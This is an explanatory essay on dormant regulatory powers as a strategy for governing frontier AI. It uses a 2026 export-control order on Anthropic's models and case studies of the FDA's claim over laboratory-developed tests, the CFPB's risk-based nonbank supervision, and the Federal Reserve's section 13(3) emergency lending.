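# Dormant regulatory authority as a strategy for governing fast-moving AI

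## What an unused regulatory power is, and why anyone would want one

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Congress had passed no law about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. The department instead used export-control law, which it had never before applied to an AI model as such, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

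A dormant authority is a legal power that an agency has, or claims to have, but has never used or has not used for a long time. Invocation is the agency's first use of the power, or its first use after a long gap. Dormant authorities are common in American government, mostly because Congress writes statutes in broad terms and seldom revisits them. Few were planned, but an agency or legislature can also hold a power back on purpose, and some people who think about AI would like governments to do so.

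### How an agency gets power and acts

US federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Congress grants these powers in organic statutes, which set out what an agency may do and in which field (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024, *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*). The Supreme Court has said that an agency "literally has no power to act" outside that grant. Most arguments about dormant authority are therefore about how to read a statute, often one older than what the agency wants to regulate.

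An agency writes a rule to bind a whole industry. It usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final text with the force of law. It can also issue an order to settle a single company's case, for instance by refusing a licence. The "is informed" letter that Commerce sent Anthropic likewise applies to one company. It is a notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. Agencies also publish guidance on how they read the law or mean to apply it. Guidance is not binding, though firms often follow it. Agencies enforce the law by demanding documents, imposing fines, negotiating settlements and suing.

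Two looser practices matter here. An agency threat is an informal statement that the agency may act against a practice, with no binding rule behind it. Enforcement discretion is an agency's reversible choice not to enforce a rule it says applies. The Trump administration exercised this discretion over the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had put export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

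Anyone injured by a federal agency's action can ask a federal court to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs this judicial review for most agencies. A court can set an action aside if the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a required procedure or failed to give a reasonable explanation. For forty years, judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains these rules in detail.

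A company generally cannot sue over a regulatory power just because it exists. The company has to show a concrete injury, and the agency must have taken a final action, meaning that it has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two cases from one appeals court. In the first, the court refused to review a document with the words "Final Guidance" in its title, because companies could ignore it without legal penalty. In the later case, it treated an agency's findings as final because the agency's next step was already plain. The difference between them is not clear-cut. Courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to act against someone. So an agency that claims authority over a subject and then does nothing can often keep that claim away from judges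 for years. The result is untested jurisdiction, meaning that an agency claims power over a subject but no court has ruled on the claim.

### Four ways a power comes to lie unused

Powers go unused for different reasons, and the reason affects what a court or a company will later doubt about them.

- Congress grants a power and the agency never uses it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got authority in 2010 to supervise non-bank financial firms whose conduct poses risks to consumers, and first invoked it in 2022.
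- An agency reads its statute as covering some activity, says so, and does not enforce. The Food and Drug Administration long held that tests which a laboratory designs and runs in-house were medical devices, and for decades mostly left them alone.
- An agency takes an old, general power and stretches it to a new object. The Environmental Protection Agency used the Clean Air Act, which Congress built in 1970 and last substantially changed in 1990, to limit greenhouse gases.
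- A legislature writes a reserve power, which it means to lie unused until a stated condition is met. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president tax imports for up to 150 days when the country has serious international payments problems.

When Congress has granted a power that nobody has used, the dispute is usually over how far it extends, since Congress plainly gave the agency something. When an agency has claimed a power but never enforced it, the power may not exist at all. A reserve power invites a fight over whether its condition has been met. These categories overlap, because an agency can use a power regularly and still leave most of its possible reach dormant. "Is informed" letters, for example, were a fairly regular tool for controlling chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).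 The June order was new in its breadth.

Stretched powers have drawn the most argument because they raise questions about democracy as well as law. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Nondelegation for the Delegators*, note that the Federal Communications Commission based its first "open internet" order on a 1934 statute that Congress had last revised in 1996, before Wi-Fi networks or Google existed. They argue that when decades separate a grant from its use, an agency may pursue an aim that the old Congress never considered and the present one would not vote for. The old grant remains in force because repeal is hard.

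The political scientist Joseph Postell, replying in The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020), argued the reverse, that reading old statutory language for new purposes may be how law comes to reflect the wishes of the people who live under it now. This is true only to the extent that agencies follow current opinion, and they answer most directly to the president, who may want something that neither Congress nor the public does. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) give a more reassuring account of how two agencies adapted old environmental and energy statutes. They found that officials watched Congress and the courts closely and sometimes narrowed their own reach on purpose, although judges still deferred to agencies at the time.

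Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, argued that courts are more willing to accept a new reading of an old statute when Congress has shown it cannot legislate, but that this leads to "statutory mismatch", his term for old wording that fits the new problem badly. *Loper Bright* probably leaves less room for such leniency, since the Court held that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it.

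### Between having no power and using it

If an agency has no authority over a subject, a company can ignore its officials, and the government has to go to Congress before it can act. Under active regulation, the company has duties that it can read and challenge in court. Under dormant authority, the company has no duties yet, but it could be given some as soon as next month.

Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, make the fullest argument for this middle ground on AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they would need later. Bullock (2026) contrasts the idea with two rivals. Under "permissionless innovation", the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. Under precautionary regulation, developers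 must show that a system is safe before proceeding.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is broader than dormant authority. It also includes reporting requirements and whistleblower protections that would bind companies from the start, and money for expert staff. They would not be satisfied with whatever powers old statutes happen to contain. Someone could therefore accept their whole case for preparation and still object to an agency stretching a trade law to cover a chatbot.

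### The case for holding a power in reserve

The main attraction of an unused power is speed. Law tends to lag behind technology, which Bullock discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast as "the pacing problem", and the gap is unusually wide with AI. Winter and Bullock observe that AI capabilities advance in months, while governments built their regulatory institutions for a slower pace.

Congress in 2026 is a fair illustration. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) doubted that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Faisal (2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*) attributed the delay to committees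 fighting over who should lead. By December 4 there were three serious proposals, none of them law, that would each let a new regulator inside the Commerce Department block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Congress is slow to legislate in areas other than AI, too. Adler, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, finds that Congress has meaningfully revised only one major environmental statute this century. By a count that he and Walker admit is imperfect, federal agencies issued 7,263 final rules in 2015 and 2016, while Congress enacted 329 public laws.

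An agency can use a power it already has without waiting for new legislation. In August 2022, as LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts, the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an "is informed" letter that required licences, with immediate effect, for certain chips bound for China and Russia. That October the department issued a general rule on advanced chips. Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just outside the limits, and the department took until October 2023 to extend the rule to the redesigned chips, even though it waived the usual 30-day wait. Existing powers are therefore fast mainly when agencies use orders and letters, and much less so when they make rules. Orders and letters are faster because they skip public comment, which also gives outsiders the least chance to object beforehand.

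Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, make a calmer case for relying on existing authority. They argue that it is the quickest and most effective approach in the near term because some agency already regulates nearly every sector that will use AI. They tested this on aviation and found that the Federal Aviation Administration had most of the legal power it needed, but that it needed to update its procedures for checking software, training staff and licensing pilots. They also expected agencies generally to run short of AI expertise and good tests.

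Unused powers speed up regulation less than their supporters tend to admit, because an agency can invoke a power overnight but needs longer to hire people who understand the models. As of LawAI's 2024 survey, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994.

### The case against

The most basic objection is legal uncertainty. The limits of a power become clearer as agencies use it and courts rule on the resulting lawsuits. An unused power has no such rulings, so its limits are still unknown when an agency needs it.

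Section 122, the import-tax power, is a good example because Congress drafted it with some care. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports in 1971, importers sued, and Nixon asked for clearer authority. Congress granted it in January 1975, but capped the tax at 15 percent, limited it to 150 days and set conditions for its use, among them "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. That phrase came from a system of fixed exchange rates that had already collapsed, and in 1976 the government stopped publishing the statistics that had given the phrase a definite meaning. No president used the power for 51 years, so nobody had to work out what the condition now required.

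In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a different statute, and the same day he imposed new ones under Section 122, citing trade deficits among other reasons. While defending the earlier tariffs, the government's lawyers had argued that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) covers this history. In May the Court of International Trade held the new tariffs unlawful, and the government appealed the next day, according to Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). If a power with a written trigger, a cap and a time limit can create this much doubt, a power that an agency has inferred from general language will probably create more.

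A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, useful activity because they fear a power might be used against them. Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome, warned that the standard behind the June order would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it across the industry. Bullock concedes part of the worry, writing that his own proposal may look to a libertarian like handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies will not start to imagine nails. The size of the effect is hard to measure because products that were never launched leave little trace. Some of the caution that companies complain about is also caution the public would want, and that does not count against the strategy.

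The remaining objection is capture, in which a regulator's power serves a regulated firm or its allies instead of the public. Officials with unused power can choose when to use it and against whom, and a company that can influence that choice doesn't need to win a public argument over a rule. Mayer Brown relays press reports that the June order came after another US company raised concerns with senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. That does not establish capture, since a company that learns of a dangerous flaw should report it and officials should listen. But with a private letter, outsiders cannot easily tell a sound warning from a self-interested one. They have even less to go on when an agency favours a firm by leaving it alone, because courts will rarely review a decision not to enforce.

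## How an agency claims a power and holds it in reserve

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed power over laboratory-developed tests for more than thirty years before it tried to use that power in full. A federal court then ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power.

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A hospital laboratory might build one for a rare disease because no company sells a kit. Large commercial laboratories also run them on samples from across the country, to diagnose cancer or estimate someone's risk of developing a disease.

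### The 1976 law and the first claim

In May 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the FDA a full system for regulating medical devices. Manufacturers had to register, report problems and follow production standards, and many products needed premarket review, in which the FDA checks the evidence before a product goes on sale. The law's definition of a device includes "apparatus", "contrivance" and "in vitro reagent" (a substance for testing samples outside the body), but it doesn't mention laboratories or the tests they make.

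The FDA applied these requirements to the test kits that companies sold, but generally left alone the tests that laboratories made for themselves. It announced no policy. This enforcement discretion "developed as a matter of practice", the agency wrote in the preamble to *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule meant to end it. The agency gave sensible reasons for the practice. In 1976, laboratories mostly made these tests in small volumes for local patients, specialists ran them largely by hand, and the doctors who used the results tended to work in the same institution.

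The FDA first said publicly that such tests were devices in 1992, 16 years after the law passed. Critics of the 2024 rule pointed to this delay. The FDA replied that laboratories had been given notice much earlier. It cited a 1973 rule on diagnostic products that made no exception for laboratories, and a 1977 rule that excused laboratories from registering if they mainly provided a service using a device someone else had made. The agency reasoned that this exemption would have been unnecessary unless other laboratories counted as device manufacturers. The inference is fair, but a laboratory director in 1977 would have had to read the rules very closely to draw it.

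### How the FDA kept the claim alive

The easiest method was for the FDA to keep restating its position, as it did in 1997, in a rule about the reagents that laboratories buy to build their tests, and again in 2000. These statements imposed no duty on any laboratory, so there was little to sue over, and the agency could later argue that its position had never changed.

How the FDA described its restraint probably mattered more than how often it did so. It presented inaction as a choice, not a lack of power. When critics argued that it had waived its authority by not using it, the FDA answered that it knew of no legal support for the idea that an agency can waive a power granted by Congress. It cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, the 1985 Supreme Court case behind the presumption that courts may not review an agency's decision not to act. *Chaney* supports the FDA only indirectly, because it concerned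 whether courts can review inaction, not whether an agency loses a power by not using it. But the Court distinguished refusals based on an agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, which gives agencies good reason to describe inaction as a choice and never as a lack of power.

The FDA also enforced selectively. It maintained that its discretion had never covered certain tests, including those sold directly to consumers and those for declared emergencies, according to Jones Day's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule Regarding Laboratory Developed Tests* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *HHS Announcement on FDA Premarket Review of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* recounts that the agency also asserted authority over some other tests it considered higher-risk, even though it had no general guidance in force. In April 2019, for example, it sent a warning letter to Inova Genomics Laboratory,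 in Virginia, over genetic tests meant to predict how patients would respond to drugs, and wrote that it had never created a legal "carve-out" for laboratory-developed tests. The FDA uses a warning letter to accuse a company of breaking the law, but the letter carries no penalty, and courts usually do not treat it as final agency action. The FDA could therefore press its claim against one laboratory at a time with little risk that a judge would rule on it.

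The FDA stated its claim to authority over laboratory-developed tests in most detail on October 3, 2014, when it issued draft guidance for regulating them generally. The draft sorted the tests by risk. The FDA would exempt some entirely, require only notification and reports of harm for others, and apply premarket review and the remaining device requirements to the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (2014). The agency expected the whole process to take nine years. A year later it published 20 case studies of actual and potential harm to patients from unreliable tests, according to Skadden's *FDA Oversight of Laboratory-Developed Tests Continues To Evolve* (2020).

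### What weakened the claim

The FDA shelved the draft in November 2016. It said it wanted more public discussion and wanted to give the responsible committees in Congress a chance "to develop a legislative solution" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests*, 2017). In January 2017 it published a discussion paper with a possible approach but went no further. An agency can have a power and still want a better law, but once it has asked Congress for a solution, opponents will argue that it needed new legislation to act.

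They found further arguments in the VALID Act, a bill that would have moved laboratory developed tests out of the device category and into a new one with its own rules. Akin Gump's *FDA's Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests* (2023) recounts that the FDA endorsed the bill and turned to rulemaking after Congress failed to pass it in 2022. An FDA official said the rule was "just clarifying our existing authority" and that the agency needed no new power, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes long-awaited LDT enforcement rule*. Citeline's *It's Official* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, countered that the FDA could not enlarge its own jurisdiction.

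Other members of Congress had taken the opposite position. In a draft report that the law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes, the House Appropriations Committee encouraged the FDA to finish a guidance or rule on the tests within 12 months. Failed bills and committee reports are poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1976, although both sides used them.

A disclaimer from inside the government did more damage to the FDA's claim. In June 2020 the general counsel of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, wrote in a memo that the FDA's jurisdiction over these tests was "not as plenary" as its power over ordinary devices. That August the department announced that the FDA would not require premarket review of the tests without first issuing a formal rule. The FDA later pointed out that the general counsel had not denied that the tests were devices. The general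 counsel had found a legal risk in treating them as devices without a rule, and had read parts of the statute as limiting what the FDA could require. By 2024 the department no longer agreed with the memo, but critics kept quoting it.

Meanwhile, the laboratories' trade association, the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), hired two prominent constitutional lawyers, Paul Clement and Laurence Tribe, who argued in a white paper that the FDA had no such authority. One critic of the rule later cited the paper as the mainstream view of legal experts. The FDA replied that Clement and Tribe had written it for a client.

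Reliance on the FDA's restraint may have limited its power most in practice. Laboratories designed tests and doctors came to depend on them, expecting that the FDA would not intervene. In its 2024 rule, the agency acknowledged this effect on the market and decided not to enforce premarket review, or most quality requirements, against tests already on sale, because it feared patients might lose good tests. Most existing tests, including any bad ones, would therefore have escaped the strictest requirements. An agency that claimed power over AI models and then waited several years would probably face similar pressure to exempt the models people already used.

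### What waiting achieved and what it cost

Laboratories could introduce and change tests without the FDA's permission, which presumably helped patients with rare diseases most, because the cost of approval is hardest to recover on a test that few people need. The FDA also avoided reviewing a very large number of small products and kept its freedom to step in when a test raised concerns. Nobody seems to have convincingly quantified these benefits. The FDA later conceded that its estimates left out any effect on innovation.

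One drawback of holding the power in reserve was that the FDA had no reliable inventory of what was on the market, because most laboratories did not register or list their tests with it. For example, reports from several manufacturers led the FDA to discover that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, were making certain blood tests inaccurate. The makers of the affected tests in its database redesigned them, but the agency could not look up which laboratory-developed tests had the same flaw. In 2024 it thought that some laboratories might still be offering flawed tests.

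The FDA did learn from laboratories that voluntarily submitted tests for review. In a memo for the 2024 rule, it described submissions for 26 tests, all with gaps in the evidence that they worked. One was a test for monitoring acute myeloid leukaemia. The FDA found, among other problems, that the developer had tested sample stability on only one specimen instead of at least ten. The developer protested that the process had taken nine years and more than $1 million, and that doctors now used the test as standard care. The FDA replied that six rounds of optional early consultation had taken up much of that time, and that wide use does not prove a test safe and effective. The developer withdrew its application. Both accounts are plausible, and together they suggest why few laboratories would volunteer for a review they could skip lawfully, or at least safely.

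The FDA had good evidence that some laboratories sold bad tests, but thinner evidence that laboratory tests were worse as a class. New York State, which runs its own review of laboratory tests, told the FDA that design flaws, inadequate data and similar defects had kept it from approving more than half of laboratories' applications as first submitted. In a comparison of cancer tests, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant, and a later reanalysis favourable to the laboratories raised the number to 8. But the FDA conceded that another study it had cited, on tests that help select patients for immunotherapy, did not show laboratories' tests performing worse than FDA-authorised ones. It also dropped a company-funded study from its economic analysis after a critic pointed out the conflict of interest.

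The FDA's estimates of the benefits and costs of using the power covered wide ranges. Its *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Final Rule)* (2024) put the benefits at $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion a year over 20 years, with a central estimate of $3.51 billion, mostly from avoiding harm to patients through faulty tests. It put the costs at $566 million to $3.56 billion a year, with a central estimate of $1.29 billion. Both estimates use a 7 percent discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Health Care Businesses Aid Advocacy in Convincing FDA to Increase Regulatory Flexibilities* (2025) notes that the agency also expected a significant burden on many small businesses.

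Laboratories replied that regulation would stifle new tests, raise costs and reduce patients' access. The laboratory groups that sued over the rule argued that the FDA had understated the costs by several orders of magnitude, according to FDA Law Blog's *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, from a law firm that represented some of them. That claim is hard to take literally, since an understatement of even two orders of magnitude would put the cost at about $129 billion a year. The possible loss of innovation, which nobody had measured, is a more serious objection.

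### The 2024 rule and the Texas judgment

The FDA proposed its rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments, and published the final version on May 6, 2024. The rule added ten words to the agency's regulations, stating that diagnostic products are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA also planned to withdraw its enforcement discretion in five stages over four years. Laboratories would first have to report problems and handle complaints, then register and label their tests, and finally face premarket review. The agency kept its discretion for tests already on sale and for several other groups, including some tests for unmet needs and simple manual tests of the kind common in 1976. It also waived premarket review for tests that New York had approved.

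The ACLA and a member company sued within weeks, and the Association for Molecular Pathology followed in August, calling the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. The court combined the cases. The FDA's claim of authority had been very hard to challenge for three decades, but laboratories could now challenge it because the agency had finally attached duties and dates to it.

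The dispute was over whether a laboratory test is a thing or a service. Laboratories argued that a device must be a physical object, and that their tests were procedures that professionals perform. Two commenters on the rule had compared a laboratory to a restaurant, saying that the FDA regulates the pasta but not the cooking. The FDA answered that food law does cover restaurants, and that a test is an "apparatus" because it is a set of physical parts working together. It warned that under the laboratories' reading, it could check each component of a home COVID-19 test but not whether the whole test gave correct results. That example is weaker than it looks, because a company sells a home test as a finished product, and a court can treat it as a good without treating a laboratory's work as one.

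On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas vacated the entire rule. He held that devices are tangible goods and that a laboratory's testing service does not become a device because its staff use devices to perform it. He also relied on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, under which another federal agency oversees how laboratories operate. He reasoned that Congress had dealt with laboratory services in that law and had not put them under the FDA. The FDA had argued that the 1988 law was no substitute because inspectors look mainly at how each laboratory runs and much less at whether a test's design is sound. The judge treated any such gap as a matter for Congress.

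The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* less than two months after the FDA published its rule, which hurt the agency because Judge Jordan owed no deference to its reading of the statute. The FDA had said in advance that it did not need deference because the statute was clear. The judge found that the statute clearly contradicted the FDA's reading, and wrote that the agency's position also went against longstanding industry practice. The FDA had been right that an agency does not waive a power by staying silent, but it did not gain this power by asserting it for three decades.

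The FDA did not appeal, and on September 19, 2025, it removed the ten words from the regulation. MedTech Dive described the withdrawal as the formal end of a decades-long effort. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the agency called the change "ministerial" and estimated that removing the rule would forgo $3.72 billion a year in benefits and save $1.44 billion in costs, in 2024 dollars. It added that the ranges of the two estimates overlapped, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits. The regulation again classes diagnostic products as devices without mentioning who makes them. Other courts need not follow the Texas judgment, though any laboratory could cite it. The FDA neither repeated nor gave up its claim to authority over the tests in the withdrawal.

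## How an unused power is put into use

An event such as an emergency or a change of policy at the top first prompts an agency to use a dormant power. The agency then picks a legal instrument, which largely determines how fast it can move and who will want to object. The FDA tried to use its claimed power over laboratory tests through one rule for the whole industry, and a single court judgment struck the rule down. Other agencies have started with one company or with a loan. Afterwards the legislature may narrow the power, strengthen it or leave it alone.

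Two US financial institutions went through this sequence very differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took almost 20 months to place one Google subsidiary under supervision and withdrew the order six months later. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, revived a paragraph from 1932 and had $710 billion outstanding under it within eight months.

### The CFPB's power over single companies

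For decades the federal government supervised banks and credit unions, but not the other companies that lent to consumers or handled their payments. Supervision is less adversarial than enforcement. Examiners inspect a company's books and tell it what to fix, usually in confidence.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the CFPB and let it supervise some of these nonbanks. The bureau could examine any mortgage, private student or payday lender, and it could write rules to extend supervision to the "larger participants" in other markets. It could also designate a single company for supervision, in any line of consumer finance, if it had reasonable cause to determine that the company's conduct posed risks to consumers.

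The CFPB left this last power unused for more than a decade. In 2013 it wrote a procedure that gave a company notice and a chance to respond, and kept the proceeding confidential. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB proposes to narrow risk based supervision*, it declined to define "risks to consumers", saying the statute had already set the standard. It then made no publicly known use of the procedure for nine years.

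In 2022 an internal review concluded that the CFPB was neglecting the power, and in April the bureau announced that it was invoking a "dormant authority". Rohit Chopra, the director, pointed to the rapid growth of nonbanks' products and said the power would let the bureau "move as quickly as the market". He also wanted nonbanks to meet the same standards as banks. The announcement cited no scandal or emergency.

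The bureau changed its procedure at the same time to let the director publish final decisions. A company that fought a designation and lost now risked a public order describing the dangers it posed, while a company that consented could expect its designation to stay secret. The bureau revised the procedure again in April 2024, partly to encourage companies to volunteer for supervision, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB updates risk based nonbank supervision designation process* (2024).

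### World Acceptance and Google

World Acceptance, an instalment lender with more than 1,000 branches, was the first company to contest a designation and have the result published. It had over 600,000 loans outstanding, at an average annual interest rate of about 46 percent, and more than 70 percent of its new loans refinanced old ones. The bureau sent its notice on March 10, 2023, and issued the order on November 30, after two rounds of written argument and a hearing.

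In the CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2023), Chopra reasoned that "reasonable cause" requires less proof than an ordinary civil case, and that unverified consumer complaints can supply it. World Acceptance objected that it drew no more complaints than other lenders. Chopra answered that the statute didn't require an unusual number, and that he had relied on how serious they were. He defended the low bar on the grounds that designation has modest consequences. A designated company must submit reports and admit examiners, but it pays no fine, and the order doesn't find that it did anything wrong. The argument is coherent, but it makes the power very broad, because almost any sizeable lender attracts some serious complaints.

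Google Payment Corporation, a Google subsidiary, received its notice on March 20, 2023. The bureau's case came to focus on a service that let users send money to one another. According to Google Payment Corporation's *Complaint* (2024), the bureau relied on 26 unverified complaints from three years in which the service handled millions of payments. Google retired the service in June 2024, but the bureau still issued its order that November.

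The bureau and Google disagreed about whether a product that no longer existed could justify supervision. The statute covers a company that "is engaging, or has engaged, in conduct that poses risks to consumers". The bureau relied on "has engaged", and Google on the present tense of "poses". Google also argued that every financial product carries some risk, so the bureau's reading would let it supervise tens of thousands of companies. Such broad power, Google said, would be contrary to the major questions doctrine.

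Google also alleged that officials had offered to recommend secrecy if it consented, and called this a coercive threat. The CFPB has said that most companies receiving notices consented. They may have been coerced, as Google's account suggests, or they may have decided that an examination was not worth contesting.

### The retreat from 2025

Google sued on December 6, 2024, the day the bureau published the order, but no judge ruled on its arguments. On May 7, 2025, Russell Vought, the acting director under President Trump, withdrew the designation because Google had discontinued the product. The court dismissed the case at both parties' request and left Google free to sue again, according to Orrick's *District court dismisses case on CFPB's supervision of tech company* (2025). Five days later Vought withdrew World Acceptance's designation too. He explained in the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Supervisory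 Designation* (2025) that the bureau would focus on the largest banks and leave more to the states. He didn't concede in either case that the bureau had lacked the power.

The bureau then restored secrecy for contested cases from October 27, 2025. It had concluded that fear of bad publicity was pushing companies to accept supervision even when they had a good defence, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB restores CSI treatment of pose risk decisions* (2025). This criticism of the earlier procedure seems fair, but other companies can no longer read the decisions to learn what the bureau counts as a risk.

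In August 2025 the bureau also proposed to limit designations to conduct with "a high likelihood of significant harm" and a direct connection to a consumer financial product. The CFPB's *Legal Standard Applicable to Supervisory Designation Proceedings* (2025) shows that the bureau had rarely used the power, designating fewer than 20 of roughly 154,430 companies in the industries concerned. The bureau estimated that an average examination cost a company about $27,000 in labour, and that the narrower standard would prevent little more than one examination a year across the economy. Examining Google would surely cost the company more than that average, but the dispute probably did too. Google was presumably concerned mainly about the public label and the precedent.

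The bureau does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, to lead the bureau permanently (Berry, 2026, *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*). Vought's time as acting director was due to end in early August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*). The power is still in the statute, so a future director could issue notices again. A final rule with the narrower standard would make that harder, because the director would have to replace the rule first.

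### The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power

Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and Fed officials worried that sound businesses could no longer borrow. Charles Hamlin, a Fed governor, wrote to Senator Carter Glass in July 1932 that he believed, "but cannot prove", that many merchants with good collateral were unable to get credit. That month, Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act, giving the Fed a lending power it could use only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five members of the Fed's board had to agree, and the borrower had to post collateral and show that it could not get adequate credit elsewhere.

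Over the next four years the Fed made 123 loans under the section, totalling $1.5 million, the largest for $300,000. Wheelock, in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, attributes the low use partly to the interest rate, which the Fed set above the rate for member banks, and partly to laws of 1933 and 1934 that gave businesses cheaper ways to borrow from the Fed. The board let its authorisation lapse in 1936, and the Fed lent nothing to nonbank firms under the section for the next 72 years. It activated the power in 1966 and 1969 in case savings institutions and some banks outside the Federal Reserve System needed credit, but made no loans.

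In 1991 Congress removed a restriction on collateral from the section so that the Fed could lend to securities firms if something like the 1987 stock market crash happened again. This weakens the usual objection to old powers, that the legislature never considered the modern use. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* quotes a 2002 review that said some people then saw the section as a harmless anachronism, some as useful insurance, and others as "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

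The Fed began using the section again during the financial crisis. In March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was close to failure, the Fed gave it a short-term loan and then lent $29 billion against its troubled assets so that JP Morgan Chase would take it over. In September the Fed gave the insurer AIG an $85 billion credit line. That November it joined other agencies in guaranteeing more than $300 billion of Citigroup's assets, though the Fed never had to pay out. It also set up six programmes for whole classes of borrowers and used five of them.

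| Programme | Whom it supported | Participants | Peak amount outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies that issue short-term debt | 120 | $348.2 billion |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Large securities dealers, with loans of Treasury securities | 18 | $235.5 billion |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Money market funds | 11 | $152.1 billion |
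| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Large securities dealers, with overnight loans | 18 | $146.6 billion |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Investors in securities backed by loans to consumers and businesses | 177 | $48.2 billion |

The programmes peaked at different times, so the amounts do not add up to the $710 billion that the Fed had outstanding under section 13(3) in November 2008. Borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that taxpayers still bore more risk than in ordinary lending to banks, because some programmes had fewer safeguards.

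The Fed also stretched its authority under the section, which allowed loans but not purchases. To take troubled assets from Bear Stearns and AIG, it created companies and lent them the money to buy the assets. It had never written a rule on how it would use the section, though it could have at any time. Without a rule, it could move very fast, but firms could not know in advance whom it would help. It declined to rescue Lehman Brothers, an investment bank much like Bear Stearns, and the crisis worsened after Lehman went bankrupt. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later testified that Lehman's collateral was inadequate, though some of the rescues had raised the same concern.

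The Fed was faster than the CFPB mainly because it was offering money. A firm that needs a loan seldom disputes the lender's authority to make it, while a firm facing examiners has good reason to challenge their authority. The CFPB's statute also required notice and a chance to respond before each designation. An agency that wants to restrict AI models would be closer to the CFPB's position, unless its statute lets it act first and hear objections later.

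### What Congress did afterwards

The loans were unpopular, and Congress tightened control over the Fed. In 2008 it required the Fed to report on any emergency assistance within seven days, and in 2009 it allowed government auditors to examine the help given to individual firms. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the power itself. The Fed could no longer lend to a single company under section 13(3), only through programmes open to many borrowers. It needed the Treasury secretary's prior approval, could not use the section to aid a failing firm, and had to disclose borrowers' names after a delay.

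Congress also ordered the Fed to write a rule "as soon as is practicable". The Fed proposed one in 2013 and finished it in December 2015, more than five years after the law passed. Critics complained that the proposal left key terms vague, and the final version was more specific. For instance, it required at least five eligible borrowers for any programme and limited new credit to one year unless the board and the Treasury secretary agreed to an extension.

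The House twice passed bills to restrict the power further. Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, warned that such limits would effectively repeal the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis.

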